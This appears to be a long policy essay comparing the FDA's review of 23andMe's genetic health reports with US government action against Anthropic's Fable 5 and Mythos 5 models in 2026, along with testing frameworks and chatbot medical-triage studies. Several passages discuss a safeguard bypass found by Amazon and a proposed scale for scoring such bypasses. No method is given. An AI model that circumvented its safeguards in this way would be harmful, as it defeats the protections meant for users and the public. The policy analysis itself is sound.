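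That principle protects the technique for a while, but it does not cover the kind of harm officials fear, the standard they are applying or what the company must do to return its product to sale. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, and an attacker could have learned nothing from it. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* observed that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. The FDA's letter shows that an agency can withhold a sensitive detail and still explain its decision. In the public copy, a few words are blanked out as confidential business information, but the reasoning is intact.

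The haste also did harm. Organisations that used the models to find and fix their own security weaknesses lost access overnight. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an open letter in which security experts wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Gizmodo reported that President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who concluded that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

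Unexplained orders may also discourage companies from reporting dangers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, imagine a developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model. No law clearly obliges it to tell the government, and after June its executives might hesitate to do so. If they kept quiet, public health officials would lose time to prepare. This is a prediction, but the incentive is plain, because a company can plan for a known consequence, such as a two-week suspension while it makes a repair, much more easily than for an open-ended shutdown.

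Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order. The company had called its Mythos models too dangerous for general release, and the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe a firm that describes its product as a munition (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The company's warnings help explain why officials were alarmed in June, but they have no bearing on whether Fable 5, with its safeguards, was more dangerous than the models that stayed on sale.

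In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. Congress could give an agency a similar power to suspend access to an AI model at once and keep the technical details secret. To continue the suspension beyond two weeks, the agency would have to publish a summary of its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to publish its summary on 26 June, the day it let Mythos 5 partly return.

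### What testing before launch was worth

Anthropic had let American and British government testers examine Fable 5's safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that it had also notified the US government several times of the planned launch date, and that officials had not objected. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, described the model as "reviewed and cleared", but no agency had the legal power to clear it, and reviews under Executive Order 14409 were voluntary.

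The Commerce Department houses both CAISI, which tests AI for the government, and the bureau that enforces export controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part treated as grounds for an emergency order.

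Testing without a published standard lets the developer fix weaknesses before customers use the model and gives officials some idea of what to expect, but it does not establish which results are acceptable. Testers had found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find narrower ones. Amazon's discovery was no reason to withdraw the model if narrow bypasses were acceptable, and officials already had grounds to object before 9 June if they were not. The order makes sense only if this bypass was much worse than the ones everybody expected, and the company and the government had no agreed way to measure that.

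Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability and high on ease of use, since it was fairly simple. Whether that makes it an emergency depends on how the scale combines the scores. A sensible scale would give added capability the most weight, because an easy trick matters little if attackers can get the same help from a weaker model.

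Bailey proposes attaching a fixed response to each level of severity, so that a company knows in advance whether a finding will mean a repair, a pause or a withdrawal. The companies have the technical knowledge to write the severity scale, but each would benefit if flaws in its own models scored low. The government should therefore decide which scores require a model to be withdrawn, and publish that decision before the next launch.

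## Review before sale

When 23andMe applied to bring back its health reports, the FDA had no published standard for consumer genetic tests. The agency wrote one while it reviewed the company's first applications, and then applied it to later test makers. The US government's 2026 scheme for frontier AI models also provides for testing before release, but officials keep the standard secret and developers take part voluntarily.

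### De novo classification, step by step

As a new type of device, 23andMe's health reports fell automatically into class III. The usual way to avoid that classification was to identify a predicate, a similar device already on the market. The company applied for ordinary 510(k) clearance of a carrier test for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. According to Medical Xpress' *23andMe authorized by FDA to market first direct-to-consumer genetic test* (2015), the FDA found no suitable predicate and converted the application into a de novo request.

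Congress created the de novo route in 1997. At first, a maker had to file a 510(k) and receive an order placing the device in class III before it could ask for a lower class. Since 2012, a maker that knows its device has no predicate can make the request directly. Either way, the agency has 120 days to decide (FDA, *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System*, 2017).

Reviewers first list the ways the device could hurt people. For 23andMe's reports on ten health risks, they named three dangers: wrong results, customers misunderstanding what the test does, and customers misreading correct results. Reviewers then ask whether the general controls that apply to every device are enough. If not, they ask whether they know enough to write special controls that would deal with the remaining danger. If they do, the device goes into class II and the maker can sell it. If they don't,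 it stays in class III.

23andMe submitted its request for the ten reports on 28 June 2016, and the FDA granted it on 6 April 2017. The process took 282 days, more than twice the statutory period, though the count includes any time the company spent answering questions.

### What 23andMe had to show

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each de novo decision. The summary for the Bloom syndrome test, reproduced in Innolitics' *23ANDME PERSONAL GENOME SERVICE (HEREINAFTER KNOWN AS PGS)*, begins with laboratory tests of accuracy. 23andMe ran 71 samples on its chip and compared the results with sequencing. The chip correctly identified all 41 samples with one copy of the variant and all 29 with none.

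The remaining sample had two copies of the variant, and 23andMe had designed its software to return no result in such cases. The test could therefore identify healthy carriers but could not diagnose the disease. The company had built this limit on the test's intended use into the product rather than relying on a disclaimer.

To measure repeatability, two laboratories ran the same six samples 2,880 times over five days, varying the staff, machines and batches of chemicals. They got no wrong readings, but 90 runs failed a quality check and gave no reading. The FDA asked for the same kinds of evidence for the health-risk reports, which Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Genetic Health Risk Test for Hereditary Thrombophilia* summarizes. The table shows two variants from those reports beside the Bloom test. Factor V Leiden raises the risk of blood clots, and APOE ε4 raises the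 risk of late-onset Alzheimer's disease.

| | Bloom syndrome | Factor V Leiden | APOE ε4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples compared with sequencing | 71 | 203 | 555 |
| Wrong readings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat runs | 2,880 | 1,890 | 972 |
| Wrong readings in repeat runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat runs that failed a quality check | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The company also tested whether everyday activities could make the test fail, by collecting saliva from volunteers after they ate beef, chewed gum, used mouthwash or smoked. None of these activities caused a wrong reading, but some samples taken immediately afterwards contained too little saliva or DNA, so customers should wait 30 minutes before giving a sample. In another study, one laboratory could not read 8 of 105 saliva samples even on a second attempt. The label therefore has to warn that the test may fail for up to 7.6% of customers.

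The FDA required at least 99% accuracy, measured separately for people with and without each variant. For a carrier test, a company needs samples from at least 20 carriers of a common variant but only three carriers of a rare one. One error in 20 samples lowers accuracy to 95%, so a company that tests 20 has to get every one right.

A perfect score on so few samples is still weak evidence. The FDA's summaries give a 95% confidence interval for each result, and for *n* correct readings out of *n* its lower end works out as:

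lower limit = *n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

For the 41 Bloom carriers this gives 91.4%, compared with 84% for 20 carriers and 44% for three. The regulation accounts for this problem by treating a small study with no errors mainly as a check for systematic errors, and by requiring the company to use the whole chip's random error rate when it calculates predictive values. This method is reasonable for common variants, but a chip-wide average can be badly misleading for the rarest ones, where Weedon and colleagues found that chips make most of their errors.

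The Alzheimer's report shows how much one error can matter. The chip read one person with a single copy of APOE ε4 as having two, which left 126 correct readings out of 127, or 99.2%. One more mistake would have taken the figure below 99% and kept the variant out of the report. Among people of European descent, about 23.9% have one copy and 1.8% have two, so even a small error rate in the larger group adds many false results to the smaller one:

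1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 23.9 × 1/127) ≈ 90.5%

If that error rate held among customers, about one in ten of those told they had two copies would have only one, and therefore a considerably lower risk of Alzheimer's.

For the link between variant and disease, 23andMe relied on published research. More than 99% of Ashkenazi Jewish patients with Bloom syndrome have two copies of the variant in question. An Ashkenazi customer has a 1 in 107 chance of being a carrier before the test, a 99% chance after a positive result and less than 1 in 11,000 after a negative one. For the health-risk reports the FDA used a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how much more common a result is among people with the disease than among people without it. If π is a person's risk before the test and R the risk after it, then:

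R ÷ (1 − R) = LR × π ÷ (1 − π)

The FDA set a strict standard for how accurately a test read DNA, but it did not require the result to change a person's estimated risk by much. If the starting risk is 1%, a result with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises it to 2.9%. The regulation requires only that the ratio be reliably above 1, so a variant that raised the risk from 1% to 1.1% would qualify if a large enough study had ruled out chance.

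The 2017 classification excludes the most dangerous cases: prenatal tests, drug-response tests, cancer tests that could lead to risky treatment, and tests for variants that make a disease practically certain. If a test covers a grave disease with few treatments, the customer must first see a separate page and choose whether to receive the result.

Much of the rest concerned labelling. Each report must state that the test misses some variants, that lifestyle and environment also affect risk, and that nobody should change a medicine because of the test. It must also warn that another company may test different variants and reach a different result, as the GAO's volunteers found in 2010. "Increased risk" must mean the same thing in every report the company sells. 23andMe also had to show in a study that ordinary people understood all this.

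### From one company's file to a public rule

After approving the health-risk reports, the FDA turned its conditions for approval into a regulation for a new type of device, the "genetic health risk assessment system". Any company can look up the pass marks, minimum sample numbers and required warnings, then apply for 510(k) clearance using 23andMe's test as its predicate. This is normally less work than a de novo request. Sellers must also publish their accuracy data on a public website, where rivals and academics can check it.

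Publication makes mistakes easier to find. The FDA's 2015 announcement, carried in ESMO's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Direct to Consumer Genetic Carrier Test*, described a Bloom study of 123 samples, but the agency's corrected summary gives 71 for the comparison with sequencing. Outsiders can see this discrepancy and ask about it, though it does not change the decision to permit the test.

The easier route was not always faster. AncestryDNA later obtained clearance for a report on factor V Leiden, a variant 23andMe had already taken through review. Innolitics lists that application at 300 days, longer than the FDA had needed for all ten of 23andMe's reports. Updates to the formal rules can also be slow. The FDA set its conditions for drug-response tests in October 2018 but did not add them to the federal code until it issued a final order in 2025.

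The FDA went further for carrier tests. Its *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification; Class II Devices* (2017) removed the requirement to apply before sale, so a company that meets the special controls may start selling without the FDA's permission. The controls allow even a test whose positive results are mostly wrong, as long as the company tells customers. If between 5% and 50% of positive results are true, the test report must warn that the result may be false. If fewer than 5% are true, it must say that the result is "very likely to be incorrect". The hypothetical test in the discussion of accuracy, with a predictive value of 9%, would be allowed with the milder warning.

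In 2018 the FDA partly exempted health-risk reports from review before sale. Once it has reviewed a company's system, the company can add reports of the same kind without a new application. A professional organisation objected that the FDA would not check the accuracy of the added reports, and that customers would assume it had approved them. The agency replied in *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2018) that the first review shows a company can meet the 99% standard, that the standard applies to every later report, and that it would be illegal for a company to imply that the FDA had reviewed an added report.

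The organisation had the stronger argument on accuracy, because a chip that reads a common variant well may fail on a rare one. The published data offer some protection, but only if someone outside the company studies them. An exemption of this kind would be even riskier for AI models, since developers release a new model largely because it can do things the last one could not.

### Executive Order 14409

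President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was the classified benchmark of hacking ability for deciding which models are covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the defence of military networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework for developers, which works in three steps:

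1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company receives it.
3. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, such as operators of power grids or hospitals, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore come before release to trusted partners, and the order sets no period between that release and the public launch. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

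The order includes no failing score. Officials can learn that a model is extremely good at breaking into computers, but the order gives them no power to delay its release and no instructions for acting on the finding. The order's main practical use is to give defenders a head start.

One clause of the order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials may do under that section, and it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export control law against Anthropic ten days later. Another clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue if officials ignored the first clause.

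The Congressional Research Service also notes that the order provided no new money and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It adds that agencies collecting sensitive details of many companies' models would become attractive targets for spies.

The administration finished the framework on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed this to CBS News without giving details, and said that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only selected technology companies had seen a preview, and that officials had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy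 and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. According to Conner, it was still secret in mid-October.

Some of the government's testing of AI models should be secret, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed hacking test might help criminals. The FDA solved a similar problem by separating the standard from the samples. The 99% pass mark is public, but the staff who ran 23andMe's repeatability tests did not know which sample was which. The government could likewise keep the test itself classified but publish the threshold in general terms, the timetable, and what happens when a model exceeds the threshold.

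### When approval regulation works

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The FDA's review of 23andMe fits that definition. Executive Order 14409 does not, because it makes testing optional and gives no one the power to refuse permission. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic does not either, because it was a veto with no required test.

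Drug regulation works, on their account, because the regulator can identify the product and the firms, has tests that measure the risk, and can observe both testing and development. The industry's structure helps with all of this. Genetic tests met these conditions well, but frontier models in late 2026 meet only some of them.

The product is the hardest to define. The FDA authorised 23andMe to report named variants, using saliva collected in a specified tube and analysed on a specified chip, and a change that could significantly affect safety requires new data. An AI developer can alter a model's filters, standing instructions and tools without changing its weights, and customers can retrain it for their own purposes. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet the Commerce Department restored them on different dates. A regulator could define the product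 as the model plus its safeguards and tools, but would then have to decide which of the constant small changes require a new test. It would also have trouble pooling evidence, because complaints about a chatbot may concern a version that no longer exists, whereas reports from thousands of patients on one drug all concern the same molecule.

**Identifying the firms** is easier. A handful of companies sold genetic health reports, and a handful build the most capable AI models. The difficulty arises when a hospital or software company adapts someone else's model. The adapting organization knows how people will use the product but may lack the access and expertise to test it, while the original developer has both but may not know about the use. Developers of open-weight models may not even know who has adapted them.

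Tests for frontier models work well for some dangers and poorly for others. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between harms that regulators can list but can't assign a probability to and harms that nobody has yet imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and AI testers can make the same kind of mistake. Hacking is among the easier abilities to test, because a tester can set up a computer and see whether the model breaks in. A break-in proves that the model can hack, but a failure is less informative because a more skilled user might have got the model to succeed.

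The FDA could observe 23andMe's testing closely because it requires the company to write the study plan and pass criteria in advance and to report failed runs as well as successful ones. AI developers do much of their testing in-house and document it unevenly, and no federal rule requires them to report every result. Even an established regulator can lose track once its leverage is gone. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. Close supervision also takes many people, and American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

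Regulators had little need to watch the development of genetic tests, because an unsold test harms nobody and sellers have to advertise, which makes them visible. A frontier model can be dangerous before release if thieves copy its weights, so a review at release comes too late to address that risk. However, training such a model takes a large data centre, and the companies that supply the computing power are in a position to notice the training.

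Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best with a small number of large firms, which frontier AI has for now. They also stress that drug regulators get help from doctors, who control prescriptions, and insurers, who may refuse to pay for unapproved products. AI has no equivalent, but consumer genetic tests didn't have much of this help either, since customers paid for them directly and without a doctor, and the FDA still enforced its decision. That suggests the lack of this help is a smaller obstacle for AI than the changing product.

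### The arguments over licensing

The case for approval is largely about incentives, and 23andMe's history supports it well. The company received years of advice from FDA staff but produced the evidence only once its right to sell health reports depended on it. According to Carpenter and Ezell, firms generally test more when they face a demanding regulator, and a firm with more products on the way has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Frontier developers should feel that pressure strongly because they release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs.

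In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute in London proposed FDA-style checks on the most capable models, with the burden of proof on developers. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute in New York emphasised that premarket review makes companies produce information about their products that would not otherwise exist. Opponents such as the James Madison Institute answer that the leading developers already test voluntarily. They do, but a developer can stop testing when a competitor gets ahead, and it can choose which results to disclose.

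Anthropic has called for a statutory power to block model releases. Its position is easier to understand after June 2026, when the government showed that it would stop a model with or without such a law. A statute could at least specify the grounds for blocking a release, the evidence required and a right of appeal. Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic stands to benefit, because large companies cope with review more easily than start-ups do.

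The Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, two free-market think tanks, oppose licensing partly because it would delay releases. If a frontier model took 282 days to review, its developer might have a successor ready before the decision, and hospitals and banks would have gone without a better tool for defending their networks. This objection is decisive against a review that long but weaker against one with a fixed limit of 30 days, especially if the government tests while the developer is still doing its own checks. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, the main cost of approval is the experiments, not the regulator's decision, and careful developers already pay for many of those experiments.

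Opponents also fear that licensing protects established companies. The secret framework supports this fear, since the firms that saw the preview could prepare for rules their smaller competitors had not read. But that advantage came from the secrecy of a voluntary scheme. AncestryDNA, by contrast, could read what 23andMe had been required to prove. A licensing law could limit the burden on small firms by covering only models above a high capability threshold, though a start-up whose model reached it would still face the full cost.

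A third complaint is that the standards would be arbitrary. The FDA's were, to a degree. No scientific principle makes 99% acceptable and 98% unacceptable, and the Alzheimer's variant passed by a single sample. Still, 23andMe knew the figure and could plan for it. Standards for frontier models would be harder to set, because experts disagree about what to measure as well as what score should pass. An approval law should therefore start with the few dangers that have good tests, probably hacking first, and leave out general "safety" until it is defined well enough to test.

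Many libertarian writers would rely instead on lawsuits, professional duties of care and the companies' own policies. Carpenter and Ezell observe that these can exist alongside approval, as they do in medicine, where a patient can sue the maker of an approved drug. But lawsuits come after the injury, and a company may not have enough money to compensate everyone if hackers use its model to shut down a power grid.

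### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would make some form of testing compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to the FDA's model. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department could not refuse a release because of a bad result, so the bill would not create full approval regulation. The department would, however, have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

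The Congressional Research Service names two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluation of certain AI systems before use. It mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it would be more likely to catch a biased screening tool than a model that is good at hacking. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, outlines rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models.

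Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

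## Testing whether ordinary users understand the product

A doctor who orders a genetic test can explain the result and notice if the patient misunderstands it, but a customer who reads a report at home may have nobody to correct her. The FDA therefore required 23andMe to show that ordinary people understood its health reports before it could sell them without a doctor. AI developers have no such duty in the United States, although experiments have found that people using a chatbot can do far worse than the chatbot does alone.

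### How the FDA's studies worked

For the Bloom syndrome test, 23andMe recruited 678 people at five places around the country, with quotas for age, ethnicity and education. It excluded 11 of them, for reasons such as careless answers or having taken part in an earlier 23andMe study. The FDA's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, describes what the rest did:

1. They answered questions about their background, then a first set of questions on the ideas the study would test.
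2. They read a short lesson on genetic testing.
3. They read a report about a fictional person and answered questions on it.
4. They gave their opinion of the report.

The report had five versions, which differed in the fictional person's ancestry and result. The questions covered what the test was for, what it left out, which ethnic groups it suited, what the result meant and what to do next. Between 91.6% and 95.2% of answers were correct, depending on the concept.

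The 2017 regulation on health-risk reports made this method mandatory. Participants must be new to both the test and the company, have limited time, and be randomly assigned a version of the report. A doctor or genetic counsellor must justify the choice of concepts tested. For each concept, at least 90% of participants must choose the correct answer, though the FDA may accept a different threshold for some concepts.

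One of those concepts is that a person with a negative result can still be at risk. The FDA requires each report to say that the absence of a tested variant "does not rule out the presence of other genetic variants". A test question might describe a woman whose report found no variants linked to blood clots, and ask whether she has no inherited risk, may have a variant the test does not cover, or will never have a clot. The second answer is correct, and someone who read no further than "0 variants detected" would probably miss it. In the Bloom study, 11% of the people who read a negative report for someone of fully Ashkenazi descent got the limitations question wrong.

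### What a 90% average can hide

For the ten health-risk reports, 23andMe tested 764 people on seven versions, which covered three of the ten conditions. The company passed on every concept, but the pass mark applies to the average across all seven groups. This table, based on the FDA summary published by Innolitics, also gives the score of the worst group:

| Concept | All groups | Lowest group |
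|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | 90.1% | 84.3% |
| What the test found | 91.4% | 88.1% |
| Limitations | 90.9% | 86.1% |
| Relevance of ethnicity | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Meaning of the result | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Other risk factors | 92.0% | 87.3% |
| Inheritance | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| What to do next | 91.4% | 84.3% |

At least one group fell below 90% on every concept. The 73.3% score came from a report on G6PD deficiency, which can cause episodes of anaemia. Readers had to understand that the fictional customer was not at risk but that her children might be, and more than a quarter did not. 23andMe promised to explain this better on the report's FAQ page, and the FDA authorised the report. That was lenient, because a customer who has misread a report has no reason to look for further explanation.

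The published scores also leave out 70 people who, according to the staff running the sessions, had not read through the report to answer the questions. The company had planned in advance to exclude people who did not reply, turn up or consent. Of the remaining 694 people, 625 correctly identified the purpose of the test. If the 70 had counted, 63 of them would have had to answer correctly for the company to reach 90%. Excluding them makes sense for testing whether the text is clear, but some customers skip the text too, and about one in eleven participants did so even with a member of staff present.

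23andMe (2022) told the National Academies that its comprehension studies had "consistently" produced scores above 90% on each concept. A separate study, Ostergren (2015), gave 1,030 real customers sample reports on subjects including Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and a statin drug, and they averaged 79.1%. The reports and questions were different, so the lower score does not show that the company's studies were wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that buyers would score above 90%.

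Both kinds of study used sample results. A volunteer reading about a stranger's Alzheimer's risk is calmer than a customer reading about her own, and has no decision to make. A customer could answer every question correctly and still stop taking a medicine. The FDA came closer to testing how customers would act on their results when it authorised drug-response reports in 2018. Its rule, quoted in Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Pharmacogenetic Reports*, calls for a study showing that users "can use the device safely". SoundRocket, a firm that runs comprehension studies, noted that the rule covers every concept critical to safe use instead of repeating the earlier list. Even so, the FDA told customers to confirm their results with a separate test before making any medical decision.

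Most evidence about what customers actually do comes after the sale. In February 2026 the 23andMe Research Institute, the non-profit that bought 23andMe's business out of bankruptcy in 2025, announced a study of more than 1,000 customers who had learned of a serious genetic risk. Its press release, *Study Finds That Learning of Genetic Health Risks Drives Preventive Action* (2026), highlighted the healthy steps they took. These customers had all agreed to take part in research, so they may be more conscientious than the average buyer.

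### People using chatbots for medical decisions

In 2024 a team led from Oxford ran a much harder test of this kind on chatbots, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of a medical problem, such as a student's sudden, very severe headache, and asked them to act as though it were happening to them at home. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

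Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that would count as relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

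The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, which matters more for safety, but with 600 responses in each group, a real difference of about five percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

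On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time alone and 69% of the time in conversation, a loss of about 26 points. At least another 34 points were lost when the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant did not write it down. The models typically offered two or three possibilities, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

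Transcripts explain some of the earlier loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, which came out later in seven of those 16 conversations. The models also made mistakes, and one recommended the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

The models are now more than two years old, and the participants were not ill. Newer models may be better at drawing out symptoms, but the researchers said it was unclear whether better models would narrow the gap or widen it. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a far larger experiment, which randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five ways of discussing their symptoms. Its designers expected a chatbot told to ask follow-up questions to produce more accurate lists of possible causes than one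 that let the user lead. Follow-up questions would address the problem of missing information, but not the problem of participants ignoring the right answer when they received it.

### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to test

The FDA never treated a chip's accuracy as proof that customers would understand their reports, but developers and researchers still evaluate most AI models without users. For example, in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot received one message, written by another AI model, that contained everything relevant to the case, and had to pick one of four levels of urgency. This is a sensible way to test what a chatbot can recognise, but it doesn't test whether users can describe their case fully, the step that failed in more than half of the Oxford transcripts.

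Medical exam questions are an even poorer guide. Bean, Payne and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same medical conditions as their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When AI models played the patients instead of real people, they chose the right level of care 57% of the time, which was better than real people did, and their results on each scenario only weakly predicted real people's results. A developer can use simulated patients to look for faults cheaply, but a regulator should not accept them as evidence that the public can use a product safely.

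People already use chatbots to help decide whether to seek medical care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### Warnings and disclaimers

A comprehension study lets a regulator check whether people understand a warning. The timing of a warning matters too. Before customers can open 23andMe's Alzheimer's and Parkinson's reports, they must see a separate page that mentions, for example, that the result could affect their ability to buy life insurance. They therefore learn this while they can still decline to open the report.

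The usual chatbot disclaimer, that the model can make mistakes and the user should consult a professional, is much less informative than the warnings on a genetic report, which state what the test does not cover. The disclaimer appears beside good and bad answers alike, so it doesn't help the student with the headache decide whether to trust the one he got. A chatbot could be similarly specific by telling him that it cannot rule out bleeding around the brain without a scan, and that he should go to hospital now.

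More warnings would not necessarily help. *CARE-Bench* cites research in which doctors overrode a large share of automatic medication alerts, many of them inappropriate. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Users who often receive needless advice to see a doctor may learn to ignore it, and a general disclaimer cannot correct a chatbot's advice to wait in an emergency.

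### A test for one use

The main obstacle to copying the FDA's method is that a chatbot writes something new each time, whereas a genetic report is a fixed text. 23andMe could test a version on 100 people knowing that later customers would read the same words. In the Oxford study, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and a model told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room. A study of conversations can therefore only estimate how often people go wrong, and the estimate may no longer hold once the developer changes the model.

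An estimate is still useful if the regulator confines it to one decision. For a chatbot that people use to decide whether they need urgent care, a workable study would give participants a mixture of emergencies and minor complaints, let them use the product exactly as customers get it, and then ask what they would do. It would report two figures:

- **Under-triage:** the share of emergencies in which the participant chose too low a level of care.
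- **Over-triage:** the share of minor complaints in which the participant chose too high a level.

Both are necessary, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have no under-triage. The scores should come from participants' decisions, not their opinions of the chatbot. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, found no significant correlation between clinicians' and users' ratings of conversations in which 802 adults prepared for medical appointments.

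A 90% pass mark would be wrong here. Only 43% of all the responses in the Oxford study gave the right level of care, with or without a chatbot, so that mark could keep out a product that was much better than an internet search. The regulator should instead compare users of the product with people using their ordinary methods, and require evidence that the product does not make either kind of error appreciably more common. If a fraction *p* of people in each group make an error and each group has *n* responses, the 95% margin on the difference between the groups is about:

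margin = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With an error rate of 40% and 600 responses per group, the margin is 5.5 percentage points. To halve it, the study would need 2,400 responses per group. It would need that many for emergencies and the same number again for minor complaints, because each has its own error rate.

Such a study is affordable. Bean, Payne and colleagues collected their 2,400 responses in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, a total of about £2,900, though this excludes the doctors' and researchers' time. The journal article came out nearly 16 months later, by which time developers had replaced the models. A regulator could act on the results as soon as they were ready and repeat the study when a developer substantially changed the product.

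Tests would need to recruit people who resemble the product's likely users, and quotas for age and experience with chatbots would help. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients used a diagnostic chatbot before real urgent care appointments, while supervisors oversaw the conversations. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but the volunteers tended to be younger than its usual patients. A supervised trial like this would also be a good second stage for products that pass tests with invented cases, since its participants have real symptoms and real reasons to worry.

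The same experiment could test whether a disclaimer changes what users do. Researchers would show the disclaimer to a randomly chosen half of the chatbot users and hide it from the rest. If both groups sent the student with the headache to hospital equally often, the regulator should not count the disclaimer in the developer's favor.

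## Approval and release in stages

An accuracy test or a comprehension study covers one use of a product, so a regulator can allow that use without allowing others. The FDA did this with 23andMe. In 2016, the company's new customers could learn whether they carried Bloom syndrome but not whether they had a harmful BRCA variant. AI companies have also released their strongest models in stages, though mostly by choosing who gets access first.

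A seller can stage a release by claim, giving every customer the same product and gradually telling them more. It can also stage the release by user, giving the full product to a small group and then to more people, or by capability, giving everyone a weaker or more restricted version first.

### One claim at a time

23andMe's chip read far more DNA than its reports covered, so the company could usually expand them without new technology, but it needed evidence for each new claim and a report that customers could understand.

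| Date | What the FDA allowed | Evidence | Main warning that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Carrier report for Bloom syndrome | Studies of accuracy, repeatability and comprehension | Cannot diagnose the disease |
| April 2017 | Risk reports for ten conditions | The same, plus research linking each variant to disease | Other variants, lifestyle and environment also matter |
| March 2018 | Report on three BRCA variants | Accuracy and repeatability above 99% | Misses more than 1,000 other variants; confirm before acting |
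| October 2018 | Report on 33 variants that affect how the body processes medicines | Studies of accuracy, repeatability and comprehension | Do not stop or change a medicine; confirm before acting |
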